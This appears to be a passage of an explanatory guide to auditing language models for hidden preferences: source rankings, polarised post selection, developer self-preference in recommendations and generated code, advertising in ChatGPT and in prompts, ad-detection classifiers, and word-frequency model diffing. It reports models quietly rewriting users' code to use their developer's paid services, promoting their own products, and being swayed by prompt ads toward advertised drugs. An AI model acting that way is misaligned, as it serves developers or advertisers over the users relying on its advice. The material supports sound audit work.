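With *m* judges and *n* items, let *R*ᵢ be the sum of the ranks that item *i* receives. The average of these sums is always *m*(*n* + 1)/2. Kendall's W compares their spread around this average with the largest spread possible:

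S = Σ (*R*ᵢ − *m*(*n* + 1)/2)², summed over all *n* items,

W = 12S / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)].

In an invented example, three models rank the four types of source. Two give the same order, and the third puts newspapers last:

| Source | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Newspaper | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Person | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Social media user | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

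The average sum is 7.5, so the differences from it are −4.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5. Their squares add up to 33, and W is 12 × 33 / (9 × 60), or 0.73.

That is almost the same as the 0.74 in the study, but 0.74 among 13 models is stronger evidence of agreement. Random rankings by *m* models give an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.33 for three models and 0.08 for 13. The average rank correlation between pairs of models is (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is 0.60 in the example and 0.72 in the study.

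Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with different answer symbols, instructions and ways of presenting the sources, and with a second way of deriving the rankings. W stayed between 0.66 and 0.83. However, the 13 models come from only four families, and models in the same family share much of their training. W also depends only on the order of the sources, so it would be the same whether the models preferred government sources by one percentage point or by fifty. Nor does it show that the order is right, since models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake.

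### Selecting posts without names

A preference between sources can also appear when the model never sees a source's name. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash choose posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit, showing the models only the text. They used six prompts, including ones for informative posts, popular posts, and just a ranking. For each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt, the model picked ten posts from each of 100 random samples of 100 posts. This produced 54,000 picks in total.

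The models consistently chose posts that were more polarised than the mix on offer, and a measure of polarisation differed significantly from this baseline in 98.1% of the combinations. The effect was among the strongest when the prompt was only "Rank these posts", so leaving out an objective did not make the selection neutral.

For Twitter/X, the researchers also estimated each author's politics. Two other language models read the author's profile and posts, and the label counted only if they agreed. The models' selections shifted as follows:

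| Author's politics | Share of posts on offer | Average change | Share of selected posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 17.9% | +9.0 points | about 27% |
| Right-leaning | 43.4% | −4.2 points | about 39% |

On average, right-leaning authors still wrote more of the selected posts than left-leaning ones, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the shift when they describe it as an inversion of the platform's political composition. The shift also depended heavily on the prompt. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points with a prompt for posts that would provoke debate, and nothing with a prompt for popular ones.

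The models may have selected posts by subject rather than by political views. They favoured posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life, and left-leaning authors may have written more of the favoured kind. In a statistical model of the selections that already included the post's topic, polarisation and other features, the author's politics added almost nothing. The Twitter/X data also cover only 279 authors, so a few prolific ones could strongly influence the results.

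This design measures what users would see, but it can't show a preference for a name. To test that, the researchers could show the same posts again with the authors' names and profiles attached. Any change in the selection would come from the added information.

### Sound judgment or favouritism

When two sources contradict each other and there is no other evidence, preferring the more reliable one is sound judgment. Suppose that outlet A is right 90% of the time on some subject and B is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right in this case. The odds in favour of A are

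(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.9,

which means A is right with a probability of 79%. To be right as often as possible, a model should side with A every time, so a selection rate of 100% is no more proof of favouritism here than it was for the skincare brands. Giving A's version a probability of 99%, however, would be overconfident.

By this standard, the ranking in Schuster's study looks reasonable, because a civil registry is probably a better source for a date of birth than an anonymous account. The researchers decline to call any ranking correct in all contexts, since governments can serve private interests and an individual can know more than an institution. Khan's political result is harder to judge because nobody measured whether the favoured outlets were more accurate about those 3,855 events. The models were also given the full articles, which should have made the outlets' names less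 important.

One of Schuster's further experiments gives clearer evidence of poor judgment. Models initially preferred a government source to a social media user, but all 13 switched to the user's version when the researchers showed the user's table twice, even though a second copy from the same person adds no evidence. The average preference moved by 30 points. It moved by only 6 points when a second user supported the claim but the table appeared once, although another witness can add evidence. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

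Source labels can also change a model's judgments for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten conditions, including no source, "a person" and "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The person's nationality may make the statement more surprising, but it doesn't weaken the argument for it.

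To separate judgment from favouritism, an auditor has to vary the accuracy of the content independently of the label. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, show how to do the first part. They keep a question fixed and edit one assertion in the supporting text so that it points to a wrong answer. They then count how often this misleads a model on questions that it had answered correctly without the text. For a source audit, the procedure would be:

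1. Collect articles with a central claim that the auditor knows to be true, and include material in the prompt that lets the model check it, such as a table of official figures.
2. Make a second version of each article with one false figure.
3. Show both versions under each outlet's name, equally often and in separate conversations.
4. Record how often the model repeats the article's figure as fact.

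Invented results might look like this:

| Version of the article | Under A's name | Under B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 70% |
| One false figure | 60% | 20% |

The model accepts true figures more often than false ones under either name, but A's name raises acceptance by 20 points for accurate articles and by 40 points for false ones. The model can check the figures here, so if it used the name only as a substitute for checking, acceptance would differ little between the columns. The 60% is the most worrying figure because the model is passing on errors it could have caught.

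If the model can't check the claim, the auditor has to control what information the model has about the sources' reliability. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) treats a source's identity and its past reliability as separate cues, so an auditor could invent a track record and vary it independently of the name. If the model still favors source A when told that A was wrong in seven of its last ten reports and B in only one, it is relying on A's name despite the evidence.

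Published experiments give mixed results on how well models respond to the quality of evidence. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that models judging logical fallacies were largely indifferent to the stated source, much more so than people were, although this varied by model. A fallacy is visible in the text, so the source label adds less information. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), when four sources disagreed in a group conversation, one source's impossibly precise statistic shifted Claude Opus 4.5's estimate as much as a valid one did. Yet the model identified the fabrication every time when it saw the same kind of statistic alone. An auditor should therefore also test false figures alone, to find out whether a model that accepts one is unable to spot the error or is ignoring it.

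## Testing for favouritism toward the developer's products and paying advertisers

A developer may sell a browser or cloud service that its own model recommends, and an assistant's operator may take money from brands that appear in its answers. A swap experiment on a single model can't show whether the model favours its developer's products, because every model might prefer Google's name for reasons unrelated to who built it. The auditor also has to compare models from different developers.

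### The developer's models against everyone else's

For a product X made by developer D, the most useful figure is

self-preference = (rate at which D's models recommend X) − (rate at which other developers' models recommend X).

Anything that affects all models alike, such as X's quality or its prominence on the web, raises both rates and cancels out.

Parikh made this comparison with his panel of 102 models. When he asked the models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models, a self-preference of 77 percentage points. He found no such self-preference for other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other developers' models did.

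The 77 points need not reflect a commercial decision. Developers train assistants to identify themselves by name, and a model trained to identify itself as Claude may treat a request for an AI assistant as a question about itself. An auditor could test this by giving the model a different name in the system prompt. If the model then recommends the assistant with the new name, it is following its assigned identity, but if it still recommends Claude, a preference for the product is more likely.

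Parikh's comparison also doesn't measure merit, so either the 92% or the 15% could be closer to good advice. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) instead used performance benchmarks as the baseline. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the three companies' products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and other uses, then compared the rankings with test scores. On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than the scores justified, and OpenAI's models promoted their own the most. That average is equivalent to moving up one place in every five rankings, a much milder effect than Parikh found. But benchmarks don't measure price or reliability, and a model may know little about products released after its training.

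The wording of the prompt matters here, as it does when asking a model about products such as shoes. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of prompts for detecting manipulative behaviour, includes requests for a balanced comparison of language models, for the single most advanced one, and for the model's rating of its own abilities. The last is the least like a request for a recommendation. Sending all three requests to rival models as well would show how much of the self-praise is specific to one developer.

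A developer's interests can also influence judgments that aren't recommendations. A swap experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), with a control for each developer, found small effects that differed in direction. Models read a post and estimated the probability that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The post tagged the model's own developer, one of five other companies, or nobody. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the tag was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini's estimates moved slightly against Google.

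### Which company's services a model writes into code

Code is a good place to look for self-preference because programs often need an outside service, such as file storage or speech recognition, and several developers of language models sell such services. The user may never notice which service the model chose.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) begin *The Invisible Hand* with an incident of this kind. One of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead. GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

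To find out how common this was, the researchers wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses, such as speech recognition and sending email, and six tasks. One task was to write new code. For the other five, which included debugging and translation into another programming language, the prompts included code that already used a particular service. Seven models, all since replaced by newer ones, gave 591,083 usable answers.

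When the prompt supplied code, the models switched it to another provider's service in 2.0% of answers, or 11,582 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%, though Anthropic had no competing service to promote. Most of these replacements therefore look like careless rewriting rather than self-preference. They could still cause problems, because 87% of participants in a user test failed to notice the replacement and accepted the code.

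For new code, the team measured how unevenly each model spread its choices over the available providers. With the providers' counts in ascending order, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the Gini index is

GI = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ).

The index is 0 if all providers appear equally often and (*n* − 1)/*n* if only one provider appears. The median was 0.80, which would mean that only one provider appeared if there were five, but that others also appeared if there were twenty. The index also does not reflect who owns the favoured service, so a Google model that always chose Amazon would have the same score as one that always chose Google.

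Across 15 uses for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a service, most models favoured Amazon most often, while Gemini favoured Google in eight. Gemini's choices suggest self-preference, but Llama, which Meta develops, also favoured Google over Amazon. For speech recognition, DeepSeek used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers, so Gemini's rewriting of the Dragonfly program may reflect a tendency that models share.

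Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, designed a benchmark, VIBench, to separate these explanations. It has 20 programming scenarios in which several companies offer comparable services. The researchers compared ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba with three controls from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to any of the services tested. They count OpenAI's models as tied to Microsoft's services as well as OpenAI's own. For each scenario *s*, they calculate

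δₛ = (model's rate of choosing its developer's services) − (controls' average rate of choosing the same services),

and the final score is the average of δₛ over the scenarios, weighted by the number of outputs. If a piece of code uses services from two companies, each gets half a point.

The control matters because other developers' models may favour the same product. In one scenario about passing messages between programs, nearly all the models shown wrote code for Google Cloud Pub/Sub, perhaps partly because "Pub/Sub" is also the general name for the technique. A Google model's choice of it would therefore be little evidence of favouritism. Amazon's Nova Pro, however, chose Amazon's service.

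The researchers first asked for single pieces of code, collecting 15,600 in all. They then had ten of the models work as agents that built a complete project of ten files, over 2,000 runs. Four of the files matched the tasks in the first test, so the results are comparable. Scores are in percentage points above the controls:

| Model | Developer | Single piece of code | Agent building a project |
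|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | below zero | +16.3 |

Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own developer's services in the first test, and all five developers had at least one such model. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably remove the preference. Seven models with ties to a provider also ran as agents. All seven scored above zero in that setting, six of them significantly.

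Auditors who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on short requests would have found no favouritism, because its preference changed sign when it worked as an agent. Part of the change might come from seeing the whole project at once, so the team had three models write all ten files in a single reply, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 43.2% of the time in that format and 79.0% as an agent. Nova Pro used Amazon's services 23.3% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4 Mini changed much less, from 37.9% to 43.5%.

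An early choice of supplier also tends to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash picked Google for the first file, Google made up 90.3% of its choices in four later files with unrelated tasks. Staying with one supplier can be reasonable, since the project then has one bill and one set of passwords, but controls that had made the same first choice repeated it less often. Of the five models for which this comparison was possible, four exceeded the controls by 30 to 47 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded them by only 2.4.

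The program that identified services in the code agreed with human labels in 99.5% of 400 samples. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had used the same labels to improve the program. Even so, errors this small could hardly produce a 39-point gap.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ most clearly for Google. Its models were less likely than others to recommend Chrome, but more likely to write code for Google's cloud. The earlier *LLM Whisperer* (2024) found that models from Meta and Google did not favour their parent companies' products overall. Google's Gemma recommended a Google language model in only 2.6% of answers, while Meta's Llama models recommended one in at least 7.8%. Parikh found the reverse for Claude two years later.

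The difference between browsers and cloud services may come from training. Preference optimisation, which Parikh links to the move away from market leaders, would make a model less likely to recommend Chrome, whoever trained it. The choice of cloud service in code probably depends more on the examples a model has seen, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google's training data may include many good examples that use its own services. None of these studies tested whether training explains the difference, and Catal and colleagues explicitly decline to infer intent from their results.

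The findings on OpenAI may conflict partly because of how the studies define a developer's own products. Zhang's team found that models rarely preferred Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. In VIBench, both GPT models still had positive scores when the researchers counted only OpenAI's services as the models' own, so a model may favour OpenAI without favouring Microsoft.

Users can prevent some of the replacements. On a selection of prompts that often triggered them, telling GPT-4o to keep the original service cut its replacement rate from 26.9% to 7.5%. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised the rate to 35.8%, and it raised the rates of the other six models too. Khan and colleagues saw a similar difference between specific and general instructions.

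### Where a payment can enter

An advertiser's money could reach the user in three ways, and each needs its own test.

- **Beside the answer.** A separate system displays an advertisement near the model's text. The auditor has to test whether the text changes as well.
- **Inside the text the model reads.** The advertisement sits in the system prompt, a web page or the output of a tool. The auditor can add it, remove it and compare the answers.
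- **In the weights.** Training makes the brand more likely to appear, with no advertisement present. Deleting text from the prompt would have no effect.

ChatGPT's advertisements are of the first type. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), they appear to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education plans. ChatGPT labels each advertisement as sponsored and displays it separately from the answer. The system matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements. OpenAI does not allow them near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The test began in the United States. OpenAI then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August 2026 it had launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

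*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes advertisers competing in a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In such auctions, the system typically multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If brand A bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9 and brand B bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5, A wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays 1.5/0.9, or $1.67. The auction does not require any change to the model's answer.

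OpenAI states that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It cites steady user trust and a low rate of ad dismissal in support of the pilot. These figures measure users' reactions, so they would not reveal a small bias in the answers that users had failed to notice.

For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026), outside researchers Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers and usually promoted a company rather than one product.

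*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), examines who saw advertisements. The main finding was that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive them. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds were 0.98 times as high. Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, although because 0.98 is rounded, the true figure could be from 0.28 to 0.47. The researchers could not tell whether targeting, the content of the conversations or something else was responsible. They found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

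Clear visual separation between answers and advertisements is evidence that OpenAI labels its advertisements as it promised. It can't show that the answers are independent of advertisers, because a model could name an advertiser more often in the answer itself while the sponsored card appeared separately below.

### A labelled drug advertisement in the prompt

The test is much simpler when an advertisement is part of the model's input. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues ran this kind of test for *Ad-verse Effects* (*Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026). According to Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026), they gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, each with a fixed set of treatments. The models saw only the case in one condition, and in the other they saw a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before it.

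Across 258,559 answers, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The rise of 12.6 points means that roughly one in five of the answers that had gone to other treatments switched to the advertised drug, assuming few moved the other way. Because only the advertisement changed, this is strong evidence that it caused the shift. The drug study discussed earlier did not include advertisements, so it could only compare the models' recommendations with prescriptions.

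The 12.6-point average increase may be very uneven across cases. In four cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time. If all 12 models did this and each case had the same number of answers, these four cases would account for about 12 of the 12.6 points, and the other 29 would have barely changed on average. If only some models switched completely, the effect was more widespread.

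The advertisements mostly changed which acceptable treatment the models chose and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs, so their influence is hard to see in a single answer. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a sample of written answers, though they repeated its claims more often.

The advertisement's effect might have come from the drug's name, the factual claims or the promotional tone. An auditor could separate these by adding two conditions, one with the same facts in neutral prose and one with the name alone. If the neutral facts have the same effect, the model may be using relevant information, and the evidence of favouritism is weaker.

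The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise, because the experiment put the advertisement in the prompt, whereas ChatGPT shows advertisements outside its answers and away from health questions. The result matters more for assistants that use outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined advertisements from MCP servers, which connect models to tools and data through a common standard. These servers put advertisements in the results that the model reads.

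An operator can also promote a sponsor in the system prompt. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) describe another team's experiment, in which a mild hint about sponsorship led most of 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When Maier's team tried to reproduce it, only two of the 23 models were still available. An auditor who suspects a paid preference should therefore save complete answers, because the model may not be available later.

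### Testing whether answers are independent of advertising

To test OpenAI's promise, an auditor could compare how often ChatGPT names brands before and after they start advertising. But a company often begins a campaign when it launches a product, and the launch could raise its mention rate by itself. The auditor therefore needs similar brands that did not advertise. If A is the mention rate of the advertisers and N that of the matched brands, the effect of the campaign is

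D = (A_after − A_before) − (N_after − N_before).

The plans without advertisements allow a further comparison:

T = D on plans with advertisements − D on plans without them.

Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ads: advertisers | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| With ads: matched brands | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| Without ads: advertisers | 10% | 13% | +3 |
| Without ads: matched brands | 10% | 12% | +2 |

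D is 4 points on the plans with advertisements and 1 point on the others, so T is 3. The 3-point difference would be evidence that something specific to the plans with advertisements, such as a line in their system prompt, favours advertisers. The 1 point that both kinds of plan share could come from publicity on the web or from a change in the weights.

A large D with a T near zero therefore does not prove independence. If OpenAI trained a preference for advertisers into a model that serves every plan, T would not reflect it. To distinguish such a preference from the effect of publicity, the auditor can ask the same questions of an assistant without advertising, such as Claude, which Anthropic has promised to keep free of advertisements and paid placements. Publicity should also raise a brand's rate in that assistant's answers.

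In practice, the audit could run like this:

1. Use simulated accounts to collect advertisements for several months and record when each brand first appears.
2. Match each new advertiser with brands that sell similar products and had similar mention rates and search interest over several earlier weeks. A match on one week's rate could reflect chance.
3. Put the same questions, none of which names a brand, to every plan on the same days. The auditor has to use ChatGPT itself, not the API.
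4. Count brands in the answer only, leaving out the sponsored card.

Plans may also differ in their models and limits. OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day, so an auditor can make a closer comparison within that plan. Where advertising launched on different dates in different countries, an auditor could also use the countries that did not yet have it as controls.

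Simulated accounts will miss some advertisers. If a fifth of the supposedly non-paying comparison brands were also paying, and benefited equally, the measured effect would be a fifth too small. Random assignment would solve this and most of the other problems. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) ran a shopping experiment with 2,012 participants and picked a fifth of the products at random to be sponsored. If companies cooperated, an auditor could similarly randomize the start dates of real campaigns.

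Each extra comparison adds noise, so detecting the same effect takes more answers. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% took about 690 independent answers per group in a simple two-group comparison. If the rate is 10% in every other group, detecting that rise takes about 1,250 answers in each of the four groups behind D, and about 2,400 in each of the eight behind T. The total for T is about 19,000 answers, though each answer can supply data on every brand in its category.

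The number of campaigns matters more than the number of answers. With only one advertiser, a favourable news story in the same month could look exactly like an effect of the advertising, however many answers the auditor collected. The auditor should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole brands. Even then, a result of zero can't prove that advertisements have no influence. If the 95% interval for D ran from −0.5 to 0.5 points, the auditor could say only that any average effect was probably smaller than half a point.

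The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't check whether training has made a model subtly favour a product unless they have access to the training data or process. This is true of an individual user, but a large enough audit could still detect, without that access, that the model favours a product more after the advertiser pays. The audit couldn't show that training was the cause.

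### Detecting promotional passages

The tests so far require many answers. A classifier that flags advertising in a single answer would be more convenient and could run on a user's own device as an ad blocker.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several classifiers to detect advertisements in a public collection of answers from AI search engines. The collection has 30,731 answers without advertisements and 13,996 into which language models had inserted one. Some classifiers take two neighbouring sentences and estimate whether the second would follow the first in an answer without advertising. Others label each token as part of a product name, an advertiser's name, other promotional text or none of these, which also locates the advertisement within the answer. The simplest, such as a random forest, rely mainly on characteristic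 words.

The researchers then tried to evade their own classifiers by changing the advertising style. An advertisement could be overt or covert, and could appeal to emotion or reason. For the covert, rational style, they told a model to give reasons for a product while hiding the fact that it was promoting anything. The table shows the share of advertisements that each classifier caught. Newer language models wrote those in the last two columns:

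| Classifier | Same style as in training | Overt and emotional | Covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91% | 71% | 43% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 94% | 93% | 63% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| ModernBERT, tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The best classifier performed almost as well after the change of style, but the random forest, which would be the easiest to run on a phone, missed more than half of the covert advertisements.

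These results would look worse in ordinary use, where fewer answers would contain advertisements than the 31% in the test. The published precision implies that the best classifier wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without advertising, or 0.2%. At that rate, about four in five of its alarms would be correct if one answer in 100 contained a covert advertisement, but fewer than a third would be if one in 1,000 did.

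All the test advertisements were also passages added to a finished answer, so a classifier could look for the points where they were inserted. Heineking and colleagues describe proposed auctions that would not need inserted passages. Advertisers would bid to change the probabilities of the next token, so the whole answer would slightly favour the highest bidders. Heineking and colleagues expect classifiers that look for a self-contained passage to do worse on such text.

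If the bias only changes how often a brand appears, no classifier can detect it well from single answers. Suppose a payment raises brand A's mention rate from 20% to 30%, and the answers naming A read the same as before. A classifier that flags every answer naming A will flag 30% of answers after the payment and 20% before it. No other rule can widen that 10-point gap, because the two sets of answers differ only in how often they name A. An answer that leaves out A's main rival is even harder to flag, since it contains no promotional text.

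Over 500 independent answers, a model with no paid preference for A would name it about 100 times, give or take 9, and a model with one would name it about 150 times. The difference is obvious, even though each of the 150 recommendations might pass for honest advice.

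## Finding a topical habit nobody asked about and tracing it to training

The tests described so far all look for a preference the auditor already suspects, such as one for a brand, a newspaper or the developer's own cloud service. A model may also have a topical preference that nobody suspects. For example, an auditor who counts mentions of shoe brands won't discover that a model keeps bringing up beekeeping in answers about tax.

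An auditor who doesn't know which habit to look for can send the same prompts to two models, or to two versions of one model, and count every word in both sets of answers. The words whose frequency differs most are candidates for a closer look. Each model is the baseline for the other, so the comparison can't reveal a habit that both share.

### Ranking words by how much they differ

Simple rankings of the words that most distinguish two groups put the wrong words at the top. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) ranked words in US Senate speeches about abortion by the difference in their share of each party's speech. "To" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one. The shares of such common words can differ greatly by chance alone. Deleting common words beforehand is a poor remedy, because it would also delete "her", which almost certainly has political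 content in a debate about abortion.

Ranking words by ratio instead favors rare ones. A word that appears three times in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares continuations of the same texts by models and by people, and notes that many of the words with the highest ratios are extremely rare in the human text.

The weighted log-odds ratio, which Monroe and his co-authors introduced, corrects both faults. Let *y*_A be the number of times a word appears in the new version's answers and *n*_A the total number of words in them, with *y*_B and *n*_B for the old version. A small constant α keeps any count from being zero, and α₀ is α times the number of distinct words. Then

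δ = ln[(*y*_A + α) / (*n*_A + α₀ − *y*_A − α)] − ln[(*y*_B + α) / (*n*_B + α₀ − *y*_B − α)],

z = δ / √[1/(*y*_A + α) + 1/(*y*_B + α)].

The first line measures how much the word's odds have risen, and the second divides the rise by its approximate standard error. In the following invented example, each version wrote a million words, α is 0.5, and there are 50,000 distinct words:

| Word | Old version | New version | Difference | Ratio | z |
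|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 50,400 | +400 | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| goblin | 40 | 110 | +70 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| quokka | 0 | 3 | +3 | infinite | 1.3 |

The word "the" ranks first by difference and "quokka" ranks first by ratio, but only "goblin" changed by clearly more than chance would explain. With a tenth as much text, the z-score for "goblin" would be only 1.7, so this kind of search needs a lot of answers.

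*Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which compares automated feedback on school essays, keeps words that appear at least 30 times and have a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 50,000 frequent words, that z-score cutoff alone would produce about 2,500 false positives. Holm's method would require a z-score of about 4.9 for the top word, and "goblin" still exceeds that.

The z-score also treats every word as an independent draw, although a single fantasy story could supply all 70 extra mentions of goblins. Counting the answers that contain the word at least once is safer. As another safeguard, *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates z-scores on two separate benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower one, so a word must stand out in both to rank high.

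An auditor can run the same search for missing words. In an audit of DeepSeek, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares actual responses with expected ones and counts the topics in which each word is rarer or more common than expected. Such a search could reveal that a rival brand is missing from a model's answers.

### Deciding which differences are out of place

Most words near the top of such a list will be harmless, because a new version may know about newer products or format its answers differently. Someone therefore has to read the sentences where each word appears and judge whether the request called for it, as a question about Tolkien might call for "goblin" but one about a database would not.

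A language model can do the first reading and can also notice habits that have no characteristic word. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a procedure in which a model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and describes how the two sets differ. The researchers then test that description on new prompts. The new prompts are essential because the two sets in any 20 pairs will differ in some way by chance.

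*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that having a language model read the outputs was about as accurate as a method that used sparse autoencoders. The language model described broader patterns, while the autoencoders picked out particular words or syntax. The paper still describes manual checks as essential for important findings. The reading model may also share the tested model's habit and fail to flag it, so a reading model from a different developer is a sensible choice.

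The prompts and instructions have to match, or the comparison will pick up differences between users. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, handled this well by rotating agents' personas among five models in a simulated social network. They could identify the underlying model from the agents' word use with 92% accuracy, but the persona with only 33%. A model's verbal habits can thus persist when its assigned persona changes.

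### The one-word census

Auditors can compare every word in long answers or ask for one-word answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for a single word in each of 96 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. The auditor chooses the categories but doesn't have to suspect any particular answer.

The census compares each model with the pooled answers of all the others. If the other models gave an answer *c* times among *N* answers, and there are *V* distinct answers, its surprisal is

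s = −log₂[(*c* + 1) / (*N* + *V*)].

With 832 other answers and 8 distinct ones, an answer that half of the others gave has a surprisal of about 1 bit, and one that nobody else gave has 9.7 bits. A model's score is its average surprisal over all its answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

A high score can come from a stable preference or from scattered answers. Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times, while most models chose apple as their fruit. Those are preferences relative to the other models. Phi-4's answers varied much more, and its score fell by about 2 bits when Parikh repeated the test at temperature zero.

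Many models share a habit of choosing "serendipity" when asked to "pick a word". They gave it in 372 of 816 answers, or 46%. Comparing two of these models might show nothing unusual, so Parikh also used baselines from outside the group. Of the 122 words that the models gave, "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first answers in a published survey. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. The comparison is approximate because the survey covered American students around 2004 and asked them to list many examples, but the gap for oaks is too large for these differences to matter much.

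Answers about brands were similarly concentrated. When models were asked for a car brand, 94% of their answers were Toyota. When they were asked for any brand, 89% of the answers other than Nike were Apple.

One-word answers are easy to count, but they can't show which subjects a model brings up in a long conversation. They would also reveal a preference only if the auditor included the right category.

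### BehaviorBox

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, compare the probabilities that two models assign to text that neither of them wrote. The method has four steps:

1. For each word in a large collection of text, record the probability that each model gives it after reading the words before it. The researchers used about 80 million words from books, websites, academic papers and code.
2. Combine the two probabilities with 768 numbers from a third model, Longformer, which represent the word and its context.
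3. Train a sparse autoencoder to describe these combinations with a few features each, out of 3,000. The features group words that occur in similar contexts and show a similar gap between the two models.
4. Keep the features with a clear gap and have another language model label them. People then correct the labels or discard groups that make no sense.

BehaviorBox uses a sparse autoencoder but doesn't examine the activations of the models it compares. It does need their probabilities, which companies often withhold.

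Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size predicted the collection about equally well overall, but BehaviorBox found more distinct differences between them than in its other comparisons. Most of these differences involved details such as tabs, quotation marks and web addresses. BehaviorBox also found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted exclamation marks after emotional statements better than the base version did.

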